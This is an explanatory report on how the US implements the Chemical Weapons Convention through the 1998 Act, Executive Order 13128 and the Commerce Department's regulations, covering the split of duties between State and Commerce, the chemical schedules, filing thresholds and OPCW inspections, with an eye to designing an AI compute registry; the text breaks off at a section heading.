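# The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, the Commerce Department's regulations under it, and what they suggest for a compute registry

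## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention ask of governments and chemical companies?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention) is an international treaty that bans chemical weapons and puts parts of the civilian chemical industry under international monitoring. It opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997, with no end date, according to *CWC Text Excerpts*, a selection from the treaty by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers the treaty, which had 193 member states at the end of 2024. Each member state must pass laws that bind its own companies, and must name a National Authority to deal with the OPCW. In the United States, the State Department is the National Authority, but the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), handles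 most of the work with private firms. BIS also runs export controls.

That arrangement interests people who are designing a compute registry, a government record of large AI computing clusters and their owners, locations and capacity. Companies would be required to file this information. The registry would also contain commercially sensitive information about private facilities with both peaceful and dangerous uses, and the government might one day have to pass some of it to an international body.

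### The ban, and why it reaches ordinary factories

Under Article I of the Convention, each member state promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of chemicals in war. Chief Justice John Roberts summarized the history in *Bond v. United States*, a 2014 U.S. Supreme Court decision about the American law that carries out the Convention. Iraq's use of nerve agents and mustard gas against Iran in the 1980s built support for a stronger ban. In 1994 and 1995, after the treaty's text was final but before it took effect, Japanese extremists carried out two attacks with the nerve agent sarin. The Convention covers this kind of threat too, because it obliges governments to stop private persons from doing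 what it forbids.

For its first quarter-century, the OPCW spent much of its effort monitoring governments as they destroyed their chemical weapons. The United States was the last state with a declared stockpile, and it finished destroying it in July 2023. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents from eight countries (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW's remaining job is largely to keep chemical weapons from coming back. Somebody could repurpose an existing chemical plant to make them, as the OPCW points out in *Preventing the Re-Emergence of Chemical Weapons*.

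The treaty defines a chemical weapon by its intended purpose, because industry needs many of the dangerous substances that an outright ban would cover. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. A precursor is any reactant that takes part, at any stage, in making a toxic chemical. Both count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The same drum of liquid can therefore be lawful in an ink factory and a chemical weapon somewhere else. To tell which it is, an official has to ask what the plant makes, how much it makes, and where the product goes.

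### Three schedules and one very large remainder

The treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out the criteria for each and adds that the schedules only identify chemicals for monitoring and do not define chemical weapons. A poison on none of the lists is still a chemical weapon if somebody makes it for use as a weapon.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have a history as weapons or a high potential to become weapons, and that have little or no peaceful use. It includes sarin, sulfur mustard and saxitoxin, a toxin from algae. Saxitoxin has a small medical role, and BIS's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* gives a notice period of three days, instead of the usual 45, for shipping up to five milligrams of it for medical or diagnostic purposes.

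Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. One example is thiodiglycol, a precursor of sulfur mustard that manufacturers also use in water-based inks and dyes (OPCW, *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents*, 2024).

Schedule 3 is for chemicals that pose a risk and that industry may produce in bulk. It includes triethanolamine, an ingredient in personal care products, because it is a precursor of a nitrogen mustard. It also includes phosgene, a choking agent that plastics makers need. The ranking depends on industrial use as well as toxicity, so a chemical that has served as a weapon can be in Schedule 3 if enough legitimate industry depends on it. In their declarations for 2023, member states recorded transfers of about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. There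 were 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals in all.

Companies must also declare large-scale production of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (UDOCs), which are carbon compounds on none of the three lists. Acetone, a common solvent, is one. The American rules exclude carbon's oxides and sulfides and the metal carbonates, and they count only compounds that a plant makes by synthesis and isolates for use or sale as an end product. The requirement is better understood as a precaution about the plant, whose equipment and staff might be able to make chemical weapons, than about acetone itself.

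The OPCW's worldwide figures for 2024 give an idea of how it spreads its effort. They list UDOC plants as "other chemical production facilities". The last column is the OPCW's total inspector-days divided by its number of inspections.

| Class of facility | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 21 |
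| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| UDOC | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 8 |

UDOC plants make up 84 percent of declarable facilities and received more than two thirds of inspections in 2024, but each plant is rarely inspected. At the 2024 pace, inspectors would need about 32 years to visit every UDOC plant once. They inspected 39 percent of Schedule 1 facilities in that year alone.

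### Declaration, check, inspection

The OPCW has two governing bodies made up of member states, the Conference of the States Parties and a smaller Executive Council. The Conference sets the number of industry inspections each year through the budget. The Technical Secretariat, a permanent staff led by a Director-General, does the daily work. It collects the data, employs the inspectors and trains national officials. In 2024, 2,765 people attended its courses and programmes.

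A company files a declaration with its own government once its activity passes a set quantity, and the government submits a national declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Each year, governments submit one declaration on what their industry did in the past year and another on what it expects to do in the next. Of the 102 states that declared past activities in 2024, 76 met the deadline.

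In principle, declarations are then checked twice. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019), a guide for governments, recommends that each National Authority compare what plants and traders submit with information from other sources and look for discrepancies before sending anything to the OPCW. The Secretariat can then compare one country's declaration with another's. This is easiest for trade, since the sender and receiver of each shipment between members should report matching numbers. States declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold for 2023, and 567 of them, or 70 percent, showed discrepancies. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January, so the figure is better evidence of poor record-keeping than of diversion. But so many discrepancies would also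 make a real diversion harder to notice.

Inspection is the last step. On a routine inspection, the OPCW's team visits a declared facility without needing any suspicion of wrongdoing. According to BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, an overview for American companies, inspectors verify that the declaration is accurate and the activity is commercial, and they look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and signs that scheduled chemicals have been diverted to another use. A member state can also request a challenge inspection when it suspects another of a violation, though no state requested one in 2024.

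Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for unresolved doubts, in the 200 routine industry inspections that year. Eleven inspections left issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspections the inspectors recommended that the declaration include more information. Errors in declarations also sent inspectors to three plants that were not open to inspection. Routine inspection therefore mostly corrects paperwork. The most likely explanation is that companies are complying, but the method also has limits. Only six of the 200 inspections involved taking and analysing samples. The total was also below the 241 a year that the OPCW carried out from 2015 to 2019, before the pandemic cut the number to about 80.

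The larger weakness is that verification starts from what a state declares, and Syria is the usual example of how that can fail. Between 2014 and the end of 2024, the Secretariat raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration of its weapons programme and could resolve only seven. Under questioning, the Syrian government amended the declaration 20 times, disclosing a weapons production facility and work on six warfare agents that it had left out. This was a government's arsenal, so it is weak evidence of how honest chemical firms are. But the same gap applies to them, because routine inspectors go only to declared sites and will not visit a plant that nobody has declared.

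### Article VII and the National Authority

The OPCW has no direct authority over companies, so it relies on each government to regulate them. Article VII of the Convention requires every member state to adopt the measures it needs to carry out its obligations and to tell the OPCW what it has done. Each state must prohibit individuals and companies from doing what the treaty prohibits states from doing, and must make violations punishable. According to the OPCW, these national measures are especially important because verification is intrusive and covers private chemical companies as well as government sites.

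Article VII also requires each state to designate or establish a National Authority as the contact point for the OPCW and other members. It does not specify the body's form or place in government, so a state may give the task to an existing department or create a new agency. The National Authority may do all the work itself or act as a go-between for several departments that each handle a part. One or two people in a ministry can be enough in a country with hardly any chemical industry, while a country with a large industry may want a standalone agency. Britain put its National Authority in what is now the energy ministry, DESNZ, with powers from a 1996 statute, and the United States put its own in the State Department.

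This freedom was probably unavoidable. In *Bond* the Supreme Court quoted a commentator on Article VII who found it unsurprising that the treaty is "so vague on the critical matter of national implementation", because making and enforcing law, and organising a government, are sovereign acts. But the OPCW says that wherever a government places its National Authority, it must have money, staff and expertise, because its central job is to coordinate the other departments, which can include customs, police, defence, industry and health.

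### Why the United States needed a statute

The President ratified the Convention in 1997 with the Senate's consent. Ratification bound the United States but not American companies, because the Convention is what lawyers call "not self-executing." It creates obligations between states, and domestic courts cannot enforce it as federal law until Congress passes legislation. The Supreme Court described the Convention this way in *Bond*.

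The Convention places duties on governments, not on companies. A government can keep most of its treaty promises itself, as the United States could by destroying its own stockpile. But the United States had also promised the OPCW data that only private firms had and access to plants it did not own. If a manufacturer had refused to report its data or admit inspectors, the United States would have been in breach of the Convention, and the treaty gave it no power to make the manufacturer comply.

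Congress closed the gap with the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (the Act). The Act made it a crime for a person to do what the treaty prohibits, and it gave the government authority to demand information and bring in inspectors. *Bond* was a prosecution under the criminal provisions. The defendant, a microbiologist, had spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The Court read the Act narrowly, holding that Congress had not clearly meant to reach such a local crime, and did not decide how far a treaty can extend Congress's powers.

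The duties that apply to most companies are in the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote under the Act. The regulations require facilities to submit information and to give the OPCW access for inspections. They apply to every person and facility in the United States, except Defense and Energy Department sites and those of any other federal agency that tells the National Authority it wants to be exempt.

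## How do the 1998 Act and the 1999 executive order divide the work?

Commerce's authority over chemical companies comes mainly from a presidential order. The Act, which Congress passed in October 1998, made the State Department the National Authority and let the president decide which agencies would write the rules for industry. In June 1999, President Bill Clinton issued Executive Order 13128, which gave Commerce several enforcement powers and the job of writing the rules on company filings. State has to approve those rules before Commerce can issue them.

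### Eighteen months without a law

The United States ratified the Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect, but the Act did not become law until 21 October 1998. For the eighteen months in between, the government could not legally make companies report. It sent the OPCW a first declaration in May 1997 but left out commercial facilities for this reason, according to the Arms Control Association, a non-profit that supports arms control treaties. This omitted many sites. William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary for export administration, had told senators that April that about 2,000 plant sites would have to file, according to the U.S. Senate hearing transcript, *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

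Senator Richard Lugar introduced S. 610, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997*, on 17 April 1997, before the United States ratified the convention. He introduced it for himself and Senator Joseph Biden "by request", the label senators use when they put forward somebody else's draft. The draft was almost certainly the Clinton administration's. Reinsch had referred to an administration draft two days earlier, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget later endorsed S. 610 by name.

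Both houses of Congress then passed implementing legislation, but the Senate did not vote on a provision the House had added, according to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology. The legislation came to a vote again in May 1998 as part of the Iran Missile Proliferation Sanctions Act, a bill to curb Russian support for Iran's missile programmes. The Senate passed the combined bill by 90 votes to 4, Leklem (1998) reported in *CWC Implementing Legislation Passed by Senate; Future Uncertain*. The House passed it in June by 392 to 22.

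Clinton vetoed the bill on 23 June. He objected to the sanctions because he thought the bill set too low a standard of evidence for imposing them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Vetoes Sanctions Bill; Sets, Imposes New Sanctions on Russia*. In his veto message, he called it "disappointing" that Congress had attached the chemical weapons provisions, and he asked for them as a separate bill (Clinton, 1998, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The veto left the country in "technical noncompliance" with the Convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Vetoes Bill With CWC Provision* (1998). Congress instead put the legislation into a $500 billion spending package, which Clinton signed on 21 October, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Congress Finally Approves CWC Implementation Measures* (1998) reported.

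The veto explains only the last four of the eighteen months. Accounts from the time disagree about who was to blame for the earlier delay. Leklem blamed the Senate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Even in US, Treaty to Halt Chemical Arms Is Unfulfilled* (February 1998) reported that independent experts held the White House and Congress jointly responsible. The lopsided votes suggest that few members objected strongly to regulating chemical companies, though they were voting on Iran at the same time. More likely, the legislation was a low priority that kept getting caught up in other disputes. OPCW officials disliked the law that eventually passed. They were especially worried by two provisions, one letting the president block a challenge inspection on national security grounds and one keeping samples inside the United States.

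### What section 101 settles and what it leaves open

Section 101 of the Act and the full text of the executive order appear together in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The section begins by stating that the president "shall" designate the State Department as the National Authority, so the president cannot choose another department.

The Act makes the National Authority responsible for liaison with the OPCW and other member states, and for carrying out the Act in coordination with an interagency group. The group consists of the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense and Energy, the Attorney General, and the heads of any other agencies the president thinks necessary. The Secretary of State is the National Authority's Director and may use the ordinary administrative powers of a cabinet secretary to do the work.

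Under the last part, which is the most important for companies, the president "shall designate through Executive order" the agencies that will issue regulations, and the Director must report to Congress on those regulations. Section 101 mentions Commerce only as a member of the interagency group, not as the industry's regulator.

In the Act of October 1998, Congress assigned the diplomatic job and left the president to assign the regulatory job. An earlier Senate bill, S. 610, had done the reverse. It told the president to establish a National Authority without saying where in the government to put it, but it named Commerce as the department that would write the reporting rules and receive companies' reports. It also gave Commerce the power to require samples from a plant during routine inspections. For challenge inspections, the president would pick a "Lead Agency" according to its responsibilities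 and its relationship to the site.

A president could move the filing rules from Commerce to another agency by signing a new order, but would need Congress to change the law to take the National Authority role away from State.

The Act also gives State some operational work that no order can remove. Section 401 requires companies' reports to go to the Director of the National Authority, who is the Secretary of State. Commerce collects them first only because the executive order and the regulations assign it that step. A company that wants compensation from the United States because an inspection amounted to a taking of its property must notify the National Authority a year before it files in the Court of Federal Claims, and State must spend that year seeking redress through diplomacy and other means.

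### The executive order, section by section

Filings under the Act could not begin until the president had assigned the job of writing the rules, which took another eight months. A "turf battle" between the State and Commerce Departments delayed action for six of those months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Signs Order for CWC Implementation*. Clinton signed Executive Order 13128 on 25 June 1999, and it took effect just after midnight that night.

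Section 1 of the executive order designates the State Department as the US National Authority, as the Act required. Section 2 requires the department to coordinate with an interagency group that has the same four named members as the group in the Act.

Section 3 of the executive order sets out the main division of work. State, Commerce and other agencies each issue the regulations they need to carry out the Act, but Commerce issues the rules on company reports. State sets the deadline for those rules. It must also "review and approve" them before they are issued, in coordination with the interagency group, so it can block Commerce's draft.

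State's approval involves a legal test. Under section 401 of the Act, the government may demand only the reports that the National Authority reasonably needs in order to supply information to the OPCW, and the Convention limits the OPCW to the minimum information it needs for its work. Commerce's first rules, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), recorded that State and the interagency group had found that the required reports met this standard. (The bureau was renamed BIS in April 2002.) So Commerce cannot require extra information in these filings just because it would be useful for, say, export policy.

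Commerce still had choices to make as the drafter. The treaty leaves some questions to each government, such as how much of a scheduled chemical a mixture must contain before a company has to declare it. Commerce chose the lightest requirements that a reasonable reading of the treaty allowed on these questions, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation* (1999). The assessment also reports that some other member states ask their companies for much more and let officials decide what to forward. A different drafter might have preferred that approach, as far as the Act allowed it.

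Section 4 gives the Secretary of Commerce three enforcement powers:

- to obtain and execute warrants for inspecting facilities that Commerce regulates, which matters when an owner refuses entry;
- to suspend or revoke the export privileges of a person who has violated the Act's ban on chemical weapons;
- to run civil penalty cases over filings and inspections, except for the steps that the Act reserves to State.

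Sections 5 and 6 are less specific about which agency does what. Section 5 lets State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and other agencies carry out any necessary functions that the Act has not assigned. Section 6 lets the same agencies help private facilities meet their reporting duties and prepare for inspections. A company could in principle get that help from any of them, but in practice the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the government's main contact with the chemical industry, according to a more recent paperwork filing by the bureau.

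Commerce holds the companies' files, but under section 7 State decides, in coordination with the interagency group, whether to disclose a company's confidential business information in the national interest. State cannot allow a disclosure that would harm national security or law enforcement.

Section 8 amends a 1994 order that declared a national emergency over weapons of mass destruction, and puts Commerce in charge of restricting chemical imports. The import controls therefore rest on that emergency and on statutes such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. State and Commerce each restrict chemical exports under the export control powers they already had. Commerce had issued its export rules for the Convention in May 1999, a month before Clinton signed the 1999 order.

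If an agency's investigation under the order turns up a possible violation of the criminal ban on chemical weapons, section 9 requires the agency to refer it to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The FBI then coordinates with that agency and must promptly tell it about any action the FBI takes.

### From the order to working rules

Commerce published proposed regulations on 21 July 1999, less than four weeks after Clinton signed the order giving it the authority to do so, and received comments from 18 respondents. Earlier preparation probably helped it move quickly, as Reinsch had told senators two years before that companies had already tested draft forms. Commerce issued the CWCR as an interim rule on 30 December 1999, effective immediately.

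The State Department published a companion rule the same day. It covers sampling during inspections and enforcement of the reporting and inspection requirements. A company therefore has to consult both departments' regulations, although the detailed filing instructions are all in Commerce's.

Companies had until 30 March 2000, almost three years after the Convention took effect, to send Commerce their initial declarations and their annual declarations for 1997, 1998 and 1999. The interim rule stayed in force for more than six years. Commerce proposed revisions in December 2004, and the final rule took effect on 27 April 2006. It removed the outdated requirements for initial declarations, clarified many definitions, and described the roles of State and Commerce in the same terms as before (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006).

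The table shows how the Act, the order and the regulations together distribute the main tasks.

| Agency | Main tasks | Source of the task |
|---|---|---|
| State | Deals with the OPCW and sends it the US declarations; approves Commerce's filing rules; authorizes each inspection; decides on national-interest disclosures of company secrets; writes rules on sampling and enforcement | Act, sections 101, 304 and 401; order, sections 1 to 3 and 7 |
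| Commerce (BIS) | Writes the filing rules; collects and checks filings; leads the Host Team that accompanies inspectors at private plants; obtains warrants; runs most of a civil penalty case; restricts chemical imports | Order, sections 3 to 5 and 8; CWCR |
| Defense | Sits in the interagency group; may help private facilities prepare; its own sites are outside the CWCR | Act, section 101; order, sections 2, 5 and 6; CWCR |
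| Energy | Same as Defense | Same as Defense |
| Justice | The Attorney General sits in the interagency group and may sue people who violate the chemical weapons ban | Act, sections 101 and 201; order, section 2 |
| FBI | Takes referrals of possible chemical weapons crimes and coordinates with the agency that sent them | Order, section 9 |

A company sends an ordinary declaration to Commerce, which checks it and combines its figures with those of other companies. Commerce passes the result to the Secretary of State, who serves as Director of the National Authority, and State transmits it to The Hague. For an inspection of a private plant, State has to authorize the visit and notify the owner, and Commerce leads the American team on site.

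### Government sites

Commerce does not regulate every site in the country. Defense and Energy sites are automatically exempt, while the CWCR apply to any other federal agency until it opts out.

Whether the CWCR apply to a facility depends on who owns or controls it. A facility counts as the government's if the government owns or leases it, even when a contractor operates it. One commenter on the 1999 proposal asked about buildings that the government owns and rents out. Commerce replied that the CWCR apply to such a building if the tenant can independently decide how to use it. The CWCR therefore do not cover a contractor that runs a laboratory for the Energy Department, but they do cover a manufacturer that rents an old government plant to make its own products.

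The exclusion also removes some of the most sensitive work from Commerce's oversight. The Convention allows limited production of Schedule 1 chemicals for "protective purposes", such as testing defences against chemical weapons. Only two American facilities may do this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Defense Department owns and operates both. The 2006 rule therefore bans such production at every facility the CWCR cover.

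These government sites are still subject to the Convention. In the treaty's early years, before the OPCW had any declarations from American companies, it was continuously monitoring three US Army destruction facilities, as the Arms Control Association reported. The State Department represents the whole country at the OPCW, so it has to answer for the sites that Commerce regulates and those it does not.

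### The criminal ban

The ban on chemical weapons is separate from the rules on filings and inspections. Section 229 of the federal criminal code, which the Act added, makes it a crime to knowingly make, acquire, keep, transfer, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon, or to help someone else do so. A court can impose a fine, a prison term of any number of years, or both. If someone dies as a result, the penalty is death or life imprisonment. The Attorney General can also sue for up to $100,000 per violation. The ban covers conduct in the United States or by Americans abroad, and attacks on Americans or federal property anywhere. The Supreme Court read the ban narrowly in *Bond v. United States* (2014), but the ruling did not affect companies' duties to file declarations and admit inspectors, which come from other parts of the Act and carry their own penalties.

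### Why Commerce?

There is little public record of why Commerce got the job, and the executive order gives no reasons. The best contemporary source is Reinsch's testimony of April 1997, two years before the order, when he already spoke as if the matter was largely decided. He expected his bureau, the Bureau of Export Administration, to have "a key role for industry liaison". In his prepared statement, he stressed the bureau's experience of protecting company secrets in export licensing and promised to keep costs to industry low. But he was reassuring senators about how Commerce would do the work, and did not compare it with any other department.

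Export control is still the most plausible explanation. The bureau already licensed exports of many of the same chemicals, so it had staff who could classify a chemical and handle a company's confidential data. The Convention also requires trade restrictions, which Commerce would have had to enforce in any case. Reinsch planned to copy parts of the licensing system, including a service that tells a company whether the rules cover its product. The bureau's other preparations, such as the draft forms, are weaker evidence, since it may have made them only because it expected to get the job.

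The obvious alternative to Commerce was the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which already collected data from chemical manufacturers. The 1999 assessment by Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration explains that the government could not simply reuse this data because environmental rules did not cover all the relevant chemicals or the companies that process or consume them, and the Convention's deadlines were shorter. Two earlier government studies, by the Defense Nuclear Agency and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, had also found existing reports inadequate. These are good reasons to create new forms, but they don't explain why the EPA couldn't collect them. The assessment's discussion of alternatives compares only different reporting requirements and does not consider other agencies.

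One more hint is that S. 610, which named Commerce, also declared a policy of minimizing the burden on private companies and considering the effect on their competitiveness. A department whose job includes promoting American business was a natural choice for anyone with those priorities. But the six-month dispute with State shows that Commerce's role was still uncertain even after Congress had acted. Section 3 of the order reads like a settlement of that dispute, since it lets Commerce write the filing rules and gives State control over their timing and approval.

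## Which companies must file with Commerce, and how does a filing reach The Hague?

A company must file with Commerce if it makes more than a set quantity of a chemical that the Convention covers, or if it exports or imports more than a set quantity of a scheduled chemical. It must also file if it processes or consumes more than a set quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical. The production thresholds range from 100 grams a year for Schedule 1 chemicals to 200 metric tons a year for most unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (UDOCs). BIS checks and compiles the filings, and the State Department forwards them to the OPCW in The Hague.

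### How much the government may ask

Section 401 of the Act, codified in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, creates the duty to file. It covers anyone in the United States who produces, processes, consumes, exports or imports a chemical subject to the Convention, or who proposes to. They must keep records, give the government access to those records and submit reports. The reports are limited to the minimum information that the OPCW needs.

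Section 401 also bars the government, "to the extent feasible", from requiring reports that are unnecessary or that duplicate those required under another law, and agency heads must coordinate to prevent this. The qualifier makes this a weaker limit than the minimum-data rule. BIS must still periodically justify its forms, because federal agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect information. In its 2025 application, the *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, BIS stated that no other agency had already obtained the information the forms collect. Commerce had invited public comments on the renewal that March and received none.

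The minimum-data rule limits what BIS collects and keeps. Producers of Schedule 3 chemicals and UDOCs declare a range, such as 30 to 200 tons, rather than an exact figure. If a company submits a filing the regulations did not require, BIS returns the original with a letter of explanation and keeps a copy of only the letter. This protects the company's secrets, but BIS gives up its data on a plant that may be just below the threshold.

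### The thresholds

Most classes of chemical have two thresholds. A company that exceeds the lower one must file a declaration, and a site that exceeds the higher one is also open to routine inspection. BIS lists the declaration thresholds in parts 712 to 715 of the CWCR and the inspection thresholds in part 716, *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. All quantities are per calendar year.

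| Class | Company must declare if | Site is open to routine inspection if | Declarations due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | The facility produces more than 100 grams of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined | Same as for declaration | 28 February for the past year; 3 September for the next |
| Schedule 2: BZ | A plant produces, processes or consumes more than 1 kilogram | A plant passes 10 kilograms | Same |
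| Schedule 2: PFIB and amiton | A plant produces, processes or consumes more than 100 kilograms | A plant passes 1 ton | Same |
| Schedule 2: all others | A plant produces, processes or consumes more than 1 ton | A plant passes 10 tons | Same |
| Schedule 3 | A plant produces more than 30 tons of one chemical | The site's declared plants together produce more than 200 tons of it | Same |
| UDOCs | The site produces more than 200 tons of all UDOCs combined, or a plant produces more than 30 tons of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | The site produces more than 200 tons of all UDOCs combined | 28 February for the past year only |

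Schedule 2 lists three toxic chemicals, BZ, PFIB and amiton, which the regulations group as "Schedule 2A". The rest of the schedule, "Schedule 2B", consists of precursors such as thiodiglycol.

Schedule 1 has the strictest rules. A company that wants to make more than 100 grams a year must file an initial declaration 200 days before it starts, including a detailed technical description and a diagram of the facility, according to BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals*. The facility counts as approved unless BIS objects within 30 days. Private industry had no declared Schedule 1 facilities at the time of the 2025 application, so these production rules now mainly matter to companies considering opening one.

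The Schedule 2 threshold in the table applies to each activity separately. BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals* gives the example of a plant that produces 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol and consumes 300 kilograms. The total is more than a ton, but neither amount exceeds a ton alone, so the company has nothing to declare.

The test also covers three years. If a plant made more than a kilogram of BZ in 2002 and none in 2003 or 2004, the company still had to file for 2004 and enter a zero. BIS says the zeros help the OPCW see trends. Filing them also keeps a plant in the records for a while after it stops production.

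A company that is unsure whether the rules cover its chemical can ask BIS, which must answer in writing within 10 working days.

### Past and anticipated activities

A declaration on past activities covers the previous calendar year and is due on 28 February. A declaration on anticipated activities covers the next calendar year and is due on 3 September. UDOC producers declare only past activities. The eCFR's *Deadlines for Submission of Schedule 1 Declarations, Advance Notifications, Reports, and Amendments* gives the February date for Schedule 1. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2006 rule moved the Schedule 1 deadline for anticipated activities from 3 August to 3 September to give facilities more time.

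The declaration on past activities can be checked against records. The one on anticipated activities lets the OPCW inspect a plant based on its planned production, so a plant whose operator expects to pass the inspection threshold next year is open to inspection even if it made very little this year.

If a company's plans change after September, it has to file a declaration on "additionally planned activities" at least 15 days before the new work begins. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the triggers include planning to exceed the declared amount by 20 percent and moving a start or end date by more than three months. The triggers for Schedule 3 are looser.

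### A plant that grows from 45 tons to 250

Suppose a site's only plant makes 45 tons of triethanolamine a year. This is a Schedule 3 chemical, so the plant falls under the rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals*. By 3 September 2026, the company must declare that it expects to make between 30 and 200 tons in 2027. By 28 February 2027, it must declare the same range for what it made in 2026. The OPCW learns that the plant exists and roughly how much it makes, because its output is above the 30-ton declaration threshold. But the OPCW cannot pick the plant for a routine inspection unless its output passes the 200-ton inspection threshold.

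In November 2026, the company decides to make 250 tons in 2027. Its September filing is now wrong, because output will pass the inspection threshold and exceed the range it declared. If the extra production starts on 1 January, the company must tell BIS by 17 December. The site is then open to inspection, because the company expects to make more than 200 tons in the coming year.

By 28 February 2028, the company declares that it made between 200 and 1,000 tons in 2027. Even if output falls to 45 tons in 2028, the site can still be inspected that year because production in the previous calendar year also counts. The company could have gone from 250 tons to 900 during 2027 without another advance filing, since both figures are in the same range.

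The result also depends on how the company divides production among its plants. The regulations define a plant as a relatively self-contained area or building, and a plant site as one or more plants under one operational control. If three plants on the site made 150, 80 and 20 tons, the company would leave out the third, which is below 30 tons, and the other two would total 230, still enough for an inspection. But if ten plants made 25 tons each, the site would also make 250 tons, and the company would have nothing to declare. Splitting production just to avoid filing would be expensive, so this is probably a small gap for honest companies, but it would help someone who wanted to keep a site off the list. The main UDOC test doesn't have this gap because it adds up production across the whole site.

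### Declarations and reports

A declaration covers activities at a plant, and BIS sends its facility-specific information to the OPCW. A report covers only exports and imports, and the OPCW receives its figures only as part of national totals. A trading company that never makes, processes or consumes chemicals above the thresholds files only reports and is not subject to routine OPCW inspections. It must file those reports itself, not through a freight forwarder.

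For Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, the quantities that trigger a trade filing are the same as the declaration thresholds. UDOCs require no trade filing. The Schedule 2 rules appear to contain a drafting error. They set the trade threshold for amiton at 100 kilograms, but an example in the same section treats a 3-kilogram shipment as over a 1-kilogram threshold. The example was in a 2023 amendment and was still in the rules in April 2026.

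One site may have to file both a declaration and a report. If it makes thiodiglycol above the threshold and also exports more than a ton of it, the exports go in its declaration. If it also exports a Schedule 2 chemical that it does not make, those exports go in a report. All Schedule 3 trade counts as reported information, even when a declared site enters it on the same form as its production. Companies give the amount for each country to the nearest tenth of a ton, so Schedule 3 trade data is much more precise than Schedule 3 production data. This makes sense because the OPCW compares each country's totals with those of other countries.

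Schedule 1 trade is an exception to nearly all of this. The reporting rules apply to any quantity, and the company must usually notify BIS 45 days before a shipment. The United States must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the shipment, which leaves BIS and State about two weeks to handle the notice. The company also files an annual report, and the United States sends the OPCW details of each shipment instead of a national total.

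### Corrections and two short forms

A company must amend its filing if certain facts change. It has 15 days to report changes of substance, such as to the chemicals made, the production range or the number of plants, and 30 days to report a new contact person, address or owner. If an inspection turns up something that needs correcting, the company has 45 days after receiving BIS's letter to submit the amendment. It can correct small typing errors in its next filing.

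When a declared site is sold during the year, the buyer and seller can agree that one of them will file for the whole year, or each can file for the part of the year it owned the site. If they file separately, both must file even if neither passed the threshold alone. BIS adds the two filings together and returns them if the total is below the threshold. If each owner's part were judged separately, a well-timed sale could let a plant go undeclared for that year.

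Producers of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (UDOCs) file most of the declarations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has created two forms to save them work. Both are in BIS's *Activities Involving Unscheduled Discrete Organic Chemicals (UDOCs)*.

A company can file a "No Changes" form instead of the annual declaration on past activities if everything in its last declaration is still correct, apart from the dates and the name of the certifying official. The OPCW then receives the old data again. This is reasonable for plants that make the same products every year, particularly as they declare only ranges. But a company can easily sign the form without checking the figures, and the regulations do not limit how many years in a row it may use the form.

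The United States does not send the OPCW its declaration on the past year until about the end of March, so from January to March the OPCW is still working from older data. If a site made 300 tons of UDOCs in 2025 but only 150 tons in 2026, inspectors could still visit it in early 2027 because of its 2025 production. The "Change in Inspection Status" form prevents this by having BIS tell the OPCW that the site is no longer open to inspection.

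The form for 2026 is due by 14 December 2026, according to BIS's overview page for companies. The regulations give the date as 15 December, so the earlier date is safer. A site that has shut down or stopped making declarable amounts can also use the form. If a company files the form and then passes 200 tons, it must report this in its next annual declaration and explain why. A company that expects to stay below 200 tons but will still have to declare can submit its annual declaration early, by the December deadline, instead of using the form.

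### What companies can leave out

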